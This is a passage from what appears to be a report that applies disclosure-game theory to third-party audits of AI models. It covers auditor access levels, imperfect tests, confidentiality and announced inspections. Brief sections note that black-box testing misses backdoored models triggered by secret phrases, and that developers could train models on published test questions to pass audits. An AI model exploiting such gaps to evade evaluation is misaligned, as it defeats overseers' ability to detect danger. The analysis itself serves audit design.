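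The auditor's presence does matter when publishing is costly. Suppose again that publishing costs 0.1 and that the developer always has evidence, so that on its own it withholds results below 0.2. Now suppose that an auditor also settles the question half the time and publishes whatever it finds. A silent developer at the threshold $t$ expects $t$ if the auditor settles the question and $t/2$ if not. It is indifferent when $t-0.1=\frac12 t+\frac12\cdot\frac t2$, so the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The developer withholds more because it knows that its model is better than its silence suggests, and the auditor may show this at no cost to the developer.

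A penalty for concealment reverses the effect. A developer that is just willing to accept the penalty knows that its model is worse than the decision-maker will infer from its silence. It therefore expects the auditor's evidence to hurt it, which makes hiding less attractive, so it publishes more. Kartik and colleagues conclude that an extra party always helps the decision-maker when there is a net penalty for concealment, but can do harm when there is a net cost of disclosure, even if the parties have opposite interests. Reducing the cost of disclosure for both parties can also hurt the decision-maker, because each may then rely more on the other. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* likewise finds that a decision-maker may prefer to consult one biased expert even when another with the opposite bias is available.

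In the two-claim example, informed parties reveal more than uninformed ones. With starting probabilities of 0.5 for the safeguard claim and 0.4 for the flaw claim, unlimited rounds between uninformed parties gave the decision-maker a payoff of only 0.5. Now suppose each party already knows whether its own claim is true and can prove it if it is. An auditor that can prove the flaw does so, because it would lose by staying silent. The developer then proves the safeguard claim if it can. Either way, the decision-maker can back a true claim. If the auditor stays silent, the decision-maker infers that the flaw isn't real and backs the safeguard claim, which is true half the time. The decision-maker's expected payoff is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as under full revelation.

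An auditor that already has proof can't refute its own claim by publishing it, so it has no reason to settle for a tie.

### Publishing at once or in turn

In *Sequential versus Simultaneous Disclosure* (2018), Hu and Sobel state the common view that simultaneous disclosure permits full revelation and sequential disclosure generally does not. In *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure* (2019), they accept the first claim with a warning and qualify the second.

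In Hu and Sobel's model, several experts have access to the same facts, and each chooses how much to disclose. Only the most complete disclosure matters. If all of them publish at once, full disclosure is always an equilibrium, as in the simultaneous games covered earlier, even if every expert dislikes it. Hu and Sobel therefore discard any strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and repeat this until no such strategies remain. In the standard case, with a single scale of disclosure and no ties, the surviving equilibrium is the one that the experts like best and that reveals least. If each expert has a favourite level of disclosure and likes other levels less the further they are from it, the decision-maker learns only as much as the most forthcoming expert wants to reveal.

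One of their examples shows that taking turns can suppress information even when simultaneous disclosure would reveal everything. Recast as an audit, the example has five levels of disclosure, with everything revealed at level 5. From best to worst, the developer ranks the levels 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 and the auditor ranks them 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. If both publish at once, no level below 5 is stable, because at level 1 the developer wants to move to 2, at 2 the auditor wants 3, at 3 the developer wants 4, and at 4 the auditor wants 5.

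If the developer goes first and each has one turn, the outcome is level 1. The developer would like to publish up to level 2, but the auditor would then go to level 3, which the developer likes least. So the developer publishes as little as possible, and the auditor prefers to stop there.

| Format | Final level of disclosure |
|---|---|
| Both publish at once | 5 |
| Developer, then auditor | 1 |
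| Auditor, then developer | 2 |
| Best format with one turn each and a promise about when to stop | 4 |
| Developer, auditor, then developer again, with a promise to stop if the auditor goes to level 3 | 5 |

The promise in the last row works because it makes level 3 a real threat. If the developer starts at level 3 or below, the auditor can end the exchange at level 3. The developer prefers 5 to 3, so it starts at level 4 or higher, and from level 4 the auditor goes to 5. Hu and Sobel prove that, with a single scale and no ties, a decision-maker that takes disclosures in turn can always match the surviving simultaneous outcome if it can choose the order, return to the same party and commit to stopping. The decision-maker can't do better than that outcome.

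In this example the parties' interests partly coincide, since both prefer level 2 to full disclosure. If their interests were strictly opposed and no two levels tied, full disclosure would be the only outcome in both formats, much as in Li and Norman's model. The format therefore matters mainly when the auditor shares some of the developer's interests. Hu and Sobel don't model how the decision-maker reasons, so in their analysis silence conceals facts but never reveals any.

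*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) is more favourable to turn-taking. It studies members of an organisation who can waste resources trying to influence decisions, for example by having subordinates fabricate data. The only arrangement that is efficient, resistant to collusion and as simple as possible is to consult opposed members publicly, one after another. The decision-maker needs neither a mediator nor the ability to commit.

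### The choice of test as a signal

An informed developer may offer to run a new public test instead of publishing the results it already has. The decision-maker then has to consider why the developer chose that test.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example knows whether its model is dangerous, while everyone else thinks it is with probability 0.6. The developer can offer a perfect test or the slanted one, which passes every safe model and about two-thirds of the dangerous ones. In one equilibrium, developers choose the slanted test whether or not their models are safe, so the choice carries no information. A pass then lowers everyone else's estimate of the probability of danger to just under 0.5, and the chance of avoiding restriction is nearly 0.8, the same as for an uninformed developer. The developer couldn't achieve this by publishing results selectively. The slanted test can achieve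 it because the test determines which dangerous models fail, and the developer has to accept the outcome.

In another equilibrium, the decision-maker concludes that a model is dangerous if its developer chooses any test other than the perfect one. Developers with safe models then choose the perfect test and those with dangerous models cannot avoid restriction, so the overall chance of avoiding it is 0.4. Developers can choose the slanted test in equilibrium only because it never fails a safe model. If it had even a small chance of doing so, a developer with a safe model would strictly prefer the perfect test, and choosing the slanted one would be incriminating. That choice need not be incriminating if the perfect test is unavailable or expensive, because a developer with a safe model then has an innocent reason to avoid it.

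### When disclosure and test design reach the same payoffs

Ali and colleagues compare the two situations in general. In one, a party commits to a test before the truth is known. In the other, it knows the truth and chooses what verifiable evidence to publish. Anything it can achieve by publishing, it can also achieve by designing a test. They prove that the converse holds approximately under three conditions. First, the party must never strictly gain from revealing everything. Second, for every statement it might make, there must be a worst case that the decision-maker can assume and that nobody would want to imitate. Third, the possible truths must form a continuous range, and the payoffs must satisfy a continuity requirement.

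The main example is a buyer who can give a seller evidence of how much a product is worth to her. If she reveals the exact value, the seller charges that much and she gains nothing. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without disclosure, the seller charges 0.5, earns 0.25 on average and leaves buyers an average gain of 0.125. Now suppose buyers prove only whether their value is above or below 0.5. The seller still charges the first group 0.5 but charges the second 0.25, so its average earnings rise to 0.3125 and buyers' average gain rises to about 0.156. Nobody reveals more, because the seller would assume the highest value consistent with any other statement and charge that.

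A developer with a good safeguard usually does gain from revealing everything, so the theorem doesn't apply to a typical audit. Ali and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Grossman's and Milgrom's model that closely resembles the quality example, except that each further improvement in the estimate is worth less to the discloser than the last. If the developer's payoff is the square root of the estimate, it would get 0.71 if it stayed silent whatever its result, but only 0.67 on average under full revelation. It would therefore like to promise silence before learning its result, but it would break that promise once it had a good one, which leads to full revelation.

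The theorem also fails when there are only a few possible truths, each with a large probability. To reproduce the effect of a slanted test, a party would have to sometimes reveal and sometimes conceal the same knowledge, which it will do only if it benefits equally from both. This is why the informed developer with a dangerous model would not choose to be one of the 200 that a slanted test exposes.

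The result is more relevant to a developer whose regulator sets the strictest requirements the developer can bear. If such a developer reveals how much it could afford to spend on safety, it is in the buyer's position. It may do better by giving a range, and the regulator may also do better than if the developer said nothing.

### Are people sceptical enough of silence?

In laboratory experiments, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, used a game in which a sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

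How much senders withheld was also strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were right. So incomplete unravelling in this experiment doesn't show that senders misunderstood the game, since they benefit from withholding bad news when receivers don't penalise it enough.

A small change to the quality example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the developer always has evidence, but a share $\lambda$ of decision-makers ignore silence and keep their estimate at 0.5, while the rest infer correctly. The developer doesn't know which kind it faces. At the threshold,

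$$t=\lambda\cdot\tfrac12+(1-\lambda)\cdot\tfrac t2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The developer withholds everything below 0.17 if one decision-maker in five is naive, and everything below 0.33 if half are. A regulator may resemble the participants who received no feedback more than those who did, because it seldom learns later what a silent developer knew.

*Hiding a Flaw* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) describes the same pattern across earlier experiments in which only one attribute mattered. Senders often withheld bad news, and receivers remained too optimistic about what was withheld. The paper's own experiment examines products with several attributes, which is closer to an audit, where a developer can publish its good results and leave out others.

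An opposed auditor with the same evidence should reduce the need for scepticism. The experiments on competing senders covered earlier don't test this directly, because their senders either did not know the facts or could misreport them.

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann study the senders' reasoning instead. To see why it should publish a mediocre result, a developer has to work out what every developer with a better result will do, and people may stop after a step or two. The experiment compared senders who decided simultaneously with senders who decided essentially in sequence, under both high and low disclosure costs. Deciding in sequence and lower costs both increased disclosure, which was virtually complete when the two were combined. A regulator overseeing several developers might therefore get more of them to disclose by announcing each disclosure as it arrives than by collecting them all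 by a common deadline, because developers that are still silent could see how few others remain.

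## How do limits on testing access change where disclosure ends?

When neither party can run a perfect test, disclosure can end before the question is settled, even though one of them would gain by settling it. A real tester may have a fixed number of queries, an error-prone test, or no access to the model's internal workings. These limits matter even if, as in the basic game, nobody knows a test's result in advance.

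Koessler and colleagues describe an access limit by listing the beliefs that a party's tests can produce and the splittings available at each one. The party chooses the best splitting on the list. On the graph of the developer's payoff, a straight line can join only points at beliefs the tests can produce. The rest of the theory still applies, including the Mertens–Zamir function that gives the value of the long game.

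### A test that misses some dangerous models

One of their examples is a test that always passes a safe model but also passes a dangerous one with probability $\varepsilon$. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2, and let the model be as likely to be dangerous as safe. Among 1,000 such models, all 500 safe ones pass, and so do 100 of the 500 dangerous ones. A model that passes is therefore dangerous with probability 100/600, or 0.167. A second run passes only 20 of those 100 dangerous models, and a third passes 4. After $n$ passes in a row, the belief that the model is dangerous is

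$$\frac{\varepsilon^n}{1+\varepsilon^n}$$

A single failure proves that the model is dangerous.

| Number of runs | Chance of passing them all | Chance of danger after passing | The same, if half of the errors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.038 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.008 | 0.092 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.091 |

If a party may run the test only once, the belief can take only three values: 0.5 if the party doesn't run it, 0.167 after a pass and 1 after a failure. After that run, the party has nothing left to disclose. With no cap on runs, the belief can get as close to 0 as the party likes. Koessler and colleagues count 0 itself as reachable, so repeated runs of the imperfect test can reveal as much as a perfect test.

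In the running example, the decision-maker restricts the model at a belief of 0.5 or more, so the developer has to run the test. It passes with probability 0.6 and then wants to stop, because another run could only hurt it. The auditor wants another run. If the auditor may run the test once, the developer's payoff falls to 0.52. If the auditor may run it any number of times, the payoff falls to 0.5, the same as under full revelation. How much the decision-maker learns therefore depends on how many runs the auditor has left when the developer is ready to stop.

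This calculation assumes that errors in separate runs are unrelated. A dangerous model might instead pass every time because the test never checks for its particular flaw. The last column of the table assumes that one dangerous model in ten always passes and that each of the others passes any given run with probability 1/9. The first run still misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, but the belief that the model is dangerous never falls below 0.091, however often the model passes.

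An access limit can also improve the decision. In the earlier example where only the auditor had tests and the starting belief was 0.3, the auditor's alarm test led the decision-maker to restrict 60 per cent of models and be right 70 per cent of the time. If the auditor has only the test that never fails a safe model, it can't produce false alarms. When the auditor can run that test once, the decision-maker restricts 24 per cent of models and is right 94 per cent of the time. When the auditor can run it without limit, the decision-maker restricts only the 30 per cent of models that are dangerous.

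### One imperfect test that both parties share

Repeating a test reveals nothing new if it always gives the same result for the same model. Suppose both parties can run one such test and no other, and the starting belief that the model is dangerous is again 0.3. A pass lowers the belief to 0.2 and a failure raises it to 0.8, so the model must pass with probability 5/6 for the average belief to remain 0.3. Of 600 such models, 180 are dangerous. 500 models pass, of which 100 are dangerous, and 100 fail, of which 80 are dangerous.

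Either party can publish the full result or a vaguer report based on it. A vaguer report would leave the belief somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, but disclosure can't stop there because, as with a perfect test, one party always gains from publishing the full result.

The parties therefore reveal everything about the test result, but the decision-maker still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. The developer's payoff is 5/6, compared with 0.7 under a perfect test. The decision-maker leaves 100 of the 180 dangerous models (56 per cent) unrestricted.

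Errors don't always favour the developer. If a pass leaves the belief at $a$ and a failure leaves it at $b$, with $a$ below 0.3 and $b$ at least 0.5, the developer's payoff is

$$\frac{b-0.3}{b-a}$$

| Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure | Developer's payoff | Dangerous models left unrestricted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.875 | 58% | 82.5% |
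| 0 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0% | 92.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.833 | 56% | 80% |

The developer benefits when a test misses a dangerous model, while false alarms help the auditor. A developer that could choose the auditor's test would want one that misses dangerous models but never fails a safe one. It would do even better with a test so weak that the decision-maker's belief that the model is dangerous would stay below 0.5 even if the model failed. The decision-maker would then never restrict the model, and the auditor would gain nothing by testing.

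That preference depends on how cautious the decision-maker is. If it restricts the model at any belief of 0.15 or more, it will still restrict after a pass that leaves the belief at 0.2. The developer then gets 0 with the imperfect test and 0.7 with a perfect one, so it has a reason to offer the auditor better access. A regulator that refuses to clear a model on weak evidence may therefore get stronger evidence without demanding access.

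### Tests that reveal all or nothing

Some limits affect how finely a party can reveal what it finds. Koessler and colleagues note that requiring a test to be verifiable by outsiders afterwards may exclude tests with a random element. All dangerous models would then get the same result, and so would all safe ones. A test for a yes-or-no property could therefore only settle the question or reveal nothing.

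When a property has more than two possible values, a test without randomness can reveal part of the truth. In the earlier example, where a model might be safe, open to misuse by experts or open to misuse by anyone, such a test can rule out the last case alone, which raises the chance that the model is safe from 70 to 78 per cent. It can't flag some safe models and not others, as the auditor's slanted test did.

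The two-lobbyist example, where the first lobbyist wins only if exactly one of them has published, has this all-or-nothing limit. If the developer is the first lobbyist and the auditor is the second, the developer's value is 1 if it goes last, 1/2 in a simultaneous round, and 0 if the auditor goes last or the game is long.

The simultaneous value is 1/2 because either party can toss a coin to decide whether to publish. The probability that exactly one party publishes is then 1/2, whatever the other party does.

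In the long game, the limit lets each party disclose only once, with no follow-up, so the auditor wins by holding its disclosure back.

### An exchange with no limit on its length

One round of disclosure can be enough when tests are unrestricted, but it is not always enough when they are coarser. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, each party controls one property, and the belief in each property can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, much as a review might allow only a few ratings. The developer's payoff is 1 if both beliefs are on the same side of one-half and 0 if they are on opposite sides.

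If both beliefs start at 1/3, the developer is winning, so the auditor tests its own property. Its best test always gives the higher rating if the property holds, and does so a quarter of the time if it doesn't. The belief about that property then moves to 0 or 2/3 with equal probability. At 0, the auditor has nothing left to test and the developer wins. At 2/3, the auditor is ahead and the developer has to reply. All later moves work the same way.

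| Belief in developer's property | Belief in auditor's property | Who tests | If that party's belief reaches 0 or 1 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | Auditor | It falls to 0 and the developer wins | It rises to 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | Developer | It falls to 0 and the auditor wins | It rises to 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | Auditor | It rises to 1 and the developer wins | It falls to 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | Developer | It rises to 1 and the auditor wins | It falls to 1/3, as at the start |

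Disclosure stops with probability 1/2 after each test. The exchange takes two tests on average and more than ten only about once in a thousand exchanges, but no fixed number of rounds is always enough. It can be long because a party that catches up with the other must also overtake it.

The value follows from two equations. Write $y$ for the developer's expected payoff when it is ahead and the auditor is about to test, and $x$ for its payoff when it is behind and about to test:

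$$y=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12x,\qquad x=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12y$$

The solution is $y=2/3$ and $x=1/3$. A perfect test would be worse for the auditor at the start. With probability 2/3, it would refute the auditor's property and the developer would win. Otherwise, the developer would have an even chance of winning. The developer's expected payoff would therefore be 5/6.

From this starting point, the exchange always ends with one property known and the other still at 1/3 or 2/3. The party with evidence left is winning and has no reason to use it. Full revelation would give the developer 5/9, less than the 2/3 it gets from this exchange, but the auditor can't force it alone. If each party instead has one turn, the developer gets 3/4 if it goes last and 1/2 if the auditor goes last or both go at once.

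A companion paper, *Splitting games over finite sets* (Koessler, Laclau and colleagues, 2024), provides an algorithm for larger sets of beliefs. It also uses finite grids to approximate the value when beliefs can vary continuously. It drops the assumption that a party can achieve in one round anything it could in two, so it covers a party that may run an imperfect test only once per round. The game still has a value, but the nearly optimal strategies in the proof depend on the history of the exchange as well as the current beliefs.

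### What different levels of access can establish

Testers of commercial AI models rarely know the limits on their access as exactly as the players in these games do. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use three access levels, taken from work by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank.

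| Level | What the tester gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, query-only ("black-box") | The model's answers and refusals, with basic documentation | Basic outside checks and a search for vulnerabilities |
| AL2, partial ("grey-box") | Also the probabilities behind the answers, fine-tuning (further training) and some internal data | Better estimates of what the model can do, and a better search for vulnerabilities |
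| AL3, full ("white-box") | Also the model's weights (its learned parameters), its training data and the developer's internal findings | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

Query-only testing resembles the test that misses some dangerous models, because a successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but failed attacks don't prove that it holds. Hurel and colleagues point out that testers can try only a limited number of inputs and may choose them in a biased way. They also cite Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argue that testers who see only inputs and outputs may misidentify what causes a model's behaviour.

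The number of queries matters most when failures are rare but random. If a dangerous model fails on average once in 10,000 queries, a tester who sends 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and one who sends 30,000 has a 5 per cent chance. An initial belief of 0.3 that the model is dangerous falls to 0.14 after 10,000 queries without a failure, and to 0.02 after 30,000. But if the model fails only after a secret phrase that no tester would think to type, further queries of the same kind barely change the belief.

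Partial access can replace some of this repetition. A tester who sees the probabilities behind an answer can calculate how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer, without waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning can help show whether a model that refuses a task is able to do it.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe how much access to a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model different evaluation techniques need. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, needs only queries. Some searches for hidden backdoors need partial access because they use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input or the model's parameters. Tracing a behaviour to the internal components that produce it needs even more access.

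Tlaie and Farrell argue that inspecting a model's internals can reveal harmful abilities that don't appear in the setting where testers query it. They concede that even developers have limited insight into how their models work. Full access therefore widens the range of beliefs a tester can reach, but it may not allow certainty, because a tester with every weight of the model may still lack a method for finding out whether it is dangerous.

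The evidence for the value of each level of access is mostly expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google, itself a developer, supported the project. Tlaie and Farrell reviewed existing techniques to argue for deeper access. Neither work measures how much more accurately testers judge the same model when they have more access, so the gain from each level is hard to express as a change in belief.

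### Access and assurance

An auditor with wide access can still reach an unreliable conclusion if it has to trust the developer about what it is testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Auditors at the higher levels rely less on information from the company and examine the whole organisation, while audits at the lower levels mainly support conclusions about a particular system.

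AAL-1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). They recommend AAL-2, which involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet.

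The basic disclosure game assumes something close to the highest level, at least for the tests it covers. In the game, everyone knows what each test was, that the party really ran it, and that the published result is complete. An audit at a lower level leaves some doubt about all three, so the same test result should change the decision-maker's belief less.

Developers also have some control over which tests an auditor can run. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of assessments that use non-public information. This resembles a game in which one party chooses the other's list of tests. The calculations for the shared test show which errors a developer would prefer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of validating methods the developer has already selected.

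Hurel and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to internal components and to versions of the model without safeguards. The code doesn't define what access is appropriate, and wider access increases the risk that someone steals or tampers with the model. A developer can therefore have a legitimate reason for a limit that also protects it from bad results.

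### Which limits more testing can overcome

Some access limits only make each test result less reliable, so a party that can keep testing will still approach certainty. Other limits reduce the set of available tests, so the parties cannot reach some beliefs however long the exchange lasts.

| Access limit | Effect | Do more rounds help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated random errors, no cap on runs | Adds noise | Yes, beliefs approach certainty |
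| A cap on the number of runs | Shrinks the set of tests | Only until the runs are used up |
| Errors that repeat in every run | Shrinks the set of tests | Only up to a fixed point |
| Queries only | Shrinks the set of tests | Only on questions that queries can settle |
| All-or-nothing results or a few fixed ratings | Shrinks the set of tests | They change who wins, and may be needed without limit |

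The same limit can delay disclosure in one case and permanently restrict it in another. Random errors do no lasting harm when an auditor can make unlimited queries, but they become permanent when it can make only a few. Conversely, an auditor with query-only access may find a new kind of attack that reveals what earlier queries could not.

Repeated testing may also never bring the auditor close to certainty if the developer keeps changing the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it. Results from earlier versions then count for less. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

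### Should an auditor announce how much it will test?

In the games above, testing access affects only what people know about the model. It can also affect the model itself if the developer anticipates the tests when deciding how carefully to comply with a rule. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies this for machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model after people ask the developer to delete that data.

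The developer chooses how much influence to leave in the model. Call this amount $k$, where 0 means complete removal. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so the developer would rather leave some influence behind. The auditor can't observe $k$ and has to rely on imperfect inspections. In the main version of the model, $m$ inspections detect the remaining influence with probability

$$1-e^{-mk}$$

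If $k$ is 0.5, one inspection detects incomplete deletion 39 per cent of the time and five detect it 92 per cent of the time. Any failed inspection leads to a fine and an order to delete more thoroughly.

Inspections cost money, so the auditor stops before detection is certain. Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of an inspection. An auditor that takes the developer's choice as given runs no inspections if $k$ is below 0.05, because the expected fine wouldn't cover the cost. It runs the most, about seven, when $k$ is around 0.14. If $k$ is 1, it needs only about three to detect the violation 95 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues therefore find that, when fines are high, an auditor may inspect less as deletion requests increase, because the developer responds by deleting less thoroughly, which makes violations easier to detect.

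They then compare unannounced inspections, where the developer has to guess the number, with inspections whose number the auditor announces in advance. The auditor always does better by announcing, even though it gives up surprise. It cares about both thorough deletion and its own budget, which is the fines it collects minus the cost of inspections. Without an announcement, the actual number of inspections can't influence what the developer does, so the auditor chooses the number that is best for its budget. With an announcement, it can take the developer's reaction into account when choosing the number.

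That doesn't necessarily mean better compliance. We can apply Lin and colleagues' formulas to a case where the fine is 20 times the cost of an inspection, requests cover 2 per cent of the data, and the auditor's two aims have equal weight.

| | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of inspections | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Influence left in the model ($k$) | 0.084 | 0.118 |
| Chance of detection | 40% | 27% |
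| Fines minus costs, in units of one inspection | 1.9 | 2.8 |

In this example, the auditor enforces a compliance level of 0.1 after a failed inspection. The developer exceeds that level when inspections are unannounced and falls short of it when they are announced. Announcing benefits the auditor because it spends less on inspections, not because the developer deletes more. If the auditor cared enough about deletion relative to its budget, it would announce at least as many inspections as it would have run unannounced, and compliance would be no weaker. Lin and colleagues conclude that regulators should reconsider unannounced audits, but people whose data remains in the model might disagree, since announcing inspections weakens compliance in this example.

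The model also assumes that inspections make independent errors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated checks of the same AI model may share errors, which would make extra inspections less useful. Inspections can also raise false alarms. If each one wrongly failed a fully compliant developer 5 per cent of the time, six independent inspections would fail it at least once with a probability of 26 per cent. The main analysis leaves out false alarms, although Lin and colleagues report that their main findings hold when they are included. They calibrated the model on a small classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 parameters, so the figures in the table are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

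In Lin and colleagues' model, the auditor announces how many inspections it will run, and knowing the number doesn't help the developer pass any one of them. If the auditor also published the test questions, the developer could train its AI model to answer them and leave the rest of the data's influence in place.

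## How do confidentiality limits change where disclosure ends?

An auditor has reason to keep its test questions secret, because publishing them can spoil the test. Developers have reason to protect their model weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the weights of a leading commercial model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and that companies and government bodies increasingly call for protecting them on national security grounds.

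A confidentiality limit restricts what a party may disclose, even if the party can run any test it likes. Its effect on where disclosure ends depends on what it still allows. The limit may keep a fact from everyone, let only the decision-maker see it, or let a party prove it without showing the evidence.

### Complete secrecy

Suppose that in the running example, where both parties can test whether the model is dangerous, a duty of confidentiality stops one or both of them from publishing any result.

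| Who must stay silent | Developer's payoff (starting belief 0.3) | Developer's payoff (starting belief 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| The auditor | 1 | Almost 0.8 |
| The developer | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

At a starting belief of 0.3, a gag on the auditor raises the developer's payoff from 0.7 to 1. The decision-maker already favors the developer at that belief, so the developer has no reason to disclose anything, and the auditor can't. A gag on the developer lowers its payoff to 0.4, because the auditor can run its slanted alarm test and the developer can't respond. Half of the models that the decision-maker then restricts are safe. A perfect test would clear them, but their developers aren't allowed to publish one.

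A confidentiality duty that binds both sides equally still favours whichever party was ahead, because it keeps the decision-maker's belief where it started. In every row except the first, the decision-maker is right only as often as it would be with no evidence, which is 70 per cent of the time when the starting belief is 0.3 and 60 per cent when it is 0.6.

In the two-claim example, where each party can test only its own claim, secrecy changes the two parties' payoffs just as much but doesn't lower the decision-maker's. With starting beliefs of 0.25 in the safeguard and 0.2 in the flaw, the developer's payoff in the long game is 0.2. By Koessler and colleagues' formulas, it rises to 1 if only the developer may disclose and falls to −0.6 if only the auditor may. An auditor that expects no reply can aim just above 0.25 instead of settling for a tie. The decision-maker gets 0.25 in all three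 cases because open-ended disclosure was not helping it.

A secrecy duty has to cover good results as well as bad ones, or the auditor's silence will reveal the bad ones. Suppose the auditor may announce that a safeguard held but not that it failed, since news of a failure might attract attackers. If everyone knows that the auditor ran a perfect test, they can infer from its silence that the safeguard failed. It often works better to keep only the method of breaking the safeguard secret. Attackers need that method, but the decision-maker may only need to know that one exists, so this narrower duty could protect the public without stopping disclosure.

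### When secrecy excuses silence

A developer that knows how good its safeguard is may still have an innocent reason for silence if it is under a duty of secrecy. Dye's model covers this case, where $q$ is now the probability that the duty bars disclosure. If the duty binds one developer in five, the others withhold every result below 0.31, so 45 per cent of all developers stay silent. More than half of these are free to publish and are hiding a poor result.

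A regulator could stop other developers from hiding behind the confidentiality duty, without learning any secrets, by certifying which developers the duty binds. A bound developer would gain from the certificate, because the decision-maker would then estimate its quality at the average of 0.5 instead of 0.31. Silence from a developer without a certificate would look like hiding, so the remaining developers would have to publish.

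This simple result holds only if the confidentiality duty is unrelated to quality. If the duty applies only to serious weaknesses, such as safeguards with a quality below 0.5, the certificate is evidence of low quality and the estimate falls to about 0.25. Timing also matters if the developer can create an excuse by signing a confidentiality agreement. An agreement signed before testing carries no information about the result, but one signed afterwards may, because developers with bad results have more reason to sign.

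Some confidentiality duties cover the result itself, so they apply to the auditor as well as the developer. If both parties know the result and have opposite interests, one of them will publish it whenever no such duty applies. When both are silent, the decision-maker can infer that the duty applies and that neither party is hiding anything by choice.

### Results that only the decision-maker sees

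Koessler and colleagues consider a milder limit, under which each party sees which tests the other has chosen but not the results. Only the decision-maker sees the results, once both parties have finished, and then acts. They find that the game then has the same value whether the parties have one simultaneous round, one turn each or no limit on turns. Each party can play its best one-round strategy on its first move.

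With starting beliefs of 0.25 and 0.2, this changes the two-claim example as follows.

| Format | Decision-maker's payoff, open results | Sealed results | Developer's payoff, open results | Sealed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on rounds | 0.25 | 0.317 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One simultaneous round | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One turn each, auditor last | 0.325 | 0.317 | −0.375 | 0.2 |
| One turn each, developer last | 0.35 | 0.317 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

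In the sealed game, as in an open simultaneous round, the developer's best test spreads the belief in the safeguard evenly between 0 and 0.5. Suppose the auditor replies with a test that aims to raise the belief in the flaw to $q$, where $q$ is between 0.2 and 0.5. The test succeeds with probability $0.2/q$, and a belief of $q$ then beats the developer's with probability $q/0.5$. The auditor's chance of winning is therefore

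$$\frac{0.2}{q}\cdot\frac{q}{0.5}=0.4$$

whatever target it picks, so knowing the design of the developer's test doesn't help. Knowing the result would help a great deal. The auditor could stay silent if it was already ahead and otherwise aim just above the developer, and it would win about 77 per cent of the time. Extra rounds don't help either. A party that learns no results between rounds could have built its whole plan into one test.

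Sealing the results therefore helps a decision-maker that can't enforce a deadline. It doesn't need to refuse late evidence, because neither side can see the other's results and respond to them. In this example, a regulator does only slightly worse with sealed results than the 0.35 it would get from open results if it could enforce one turn each, with the developer last.

When both parties can test the same property, sealing doesn't change their payoffs, because either can still secure the full-revelation payoff with a perfect test. But in the two-lobbyist example, the first lobbyist, who always loses the long game when disclosure is open, wins half the time if each lobbyist can use a sealed coin toss to hide whether it has published.

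The parties must not see even their own results. Otherwise a party could use its last result to decide whether to run another test, and its opponent could learn something from that decision. A third party, or a computer that neither side controls, would have to run the tests and report directly to the regulator. The regulator would also have to keep quiet, because a pointed follow-up question could reveal who was ahead.

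The result also depends on the parties having strictly opposed interests. In the earlier example, parties with some shared interests can both stay silent forever. Sealing doesn't prevent this, because each party still sees whether the other has run a test, which is all it needs to retaliate.

Outsiders learn much less from sealed results than the regulator does. A customer who sees only that the regulator backed the safeguard claim should raise its belief in the safeguard from 0.25 to about 0.31. The regulator's belief could be anywhere up to 0.5.

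### Proving a result without showing the model

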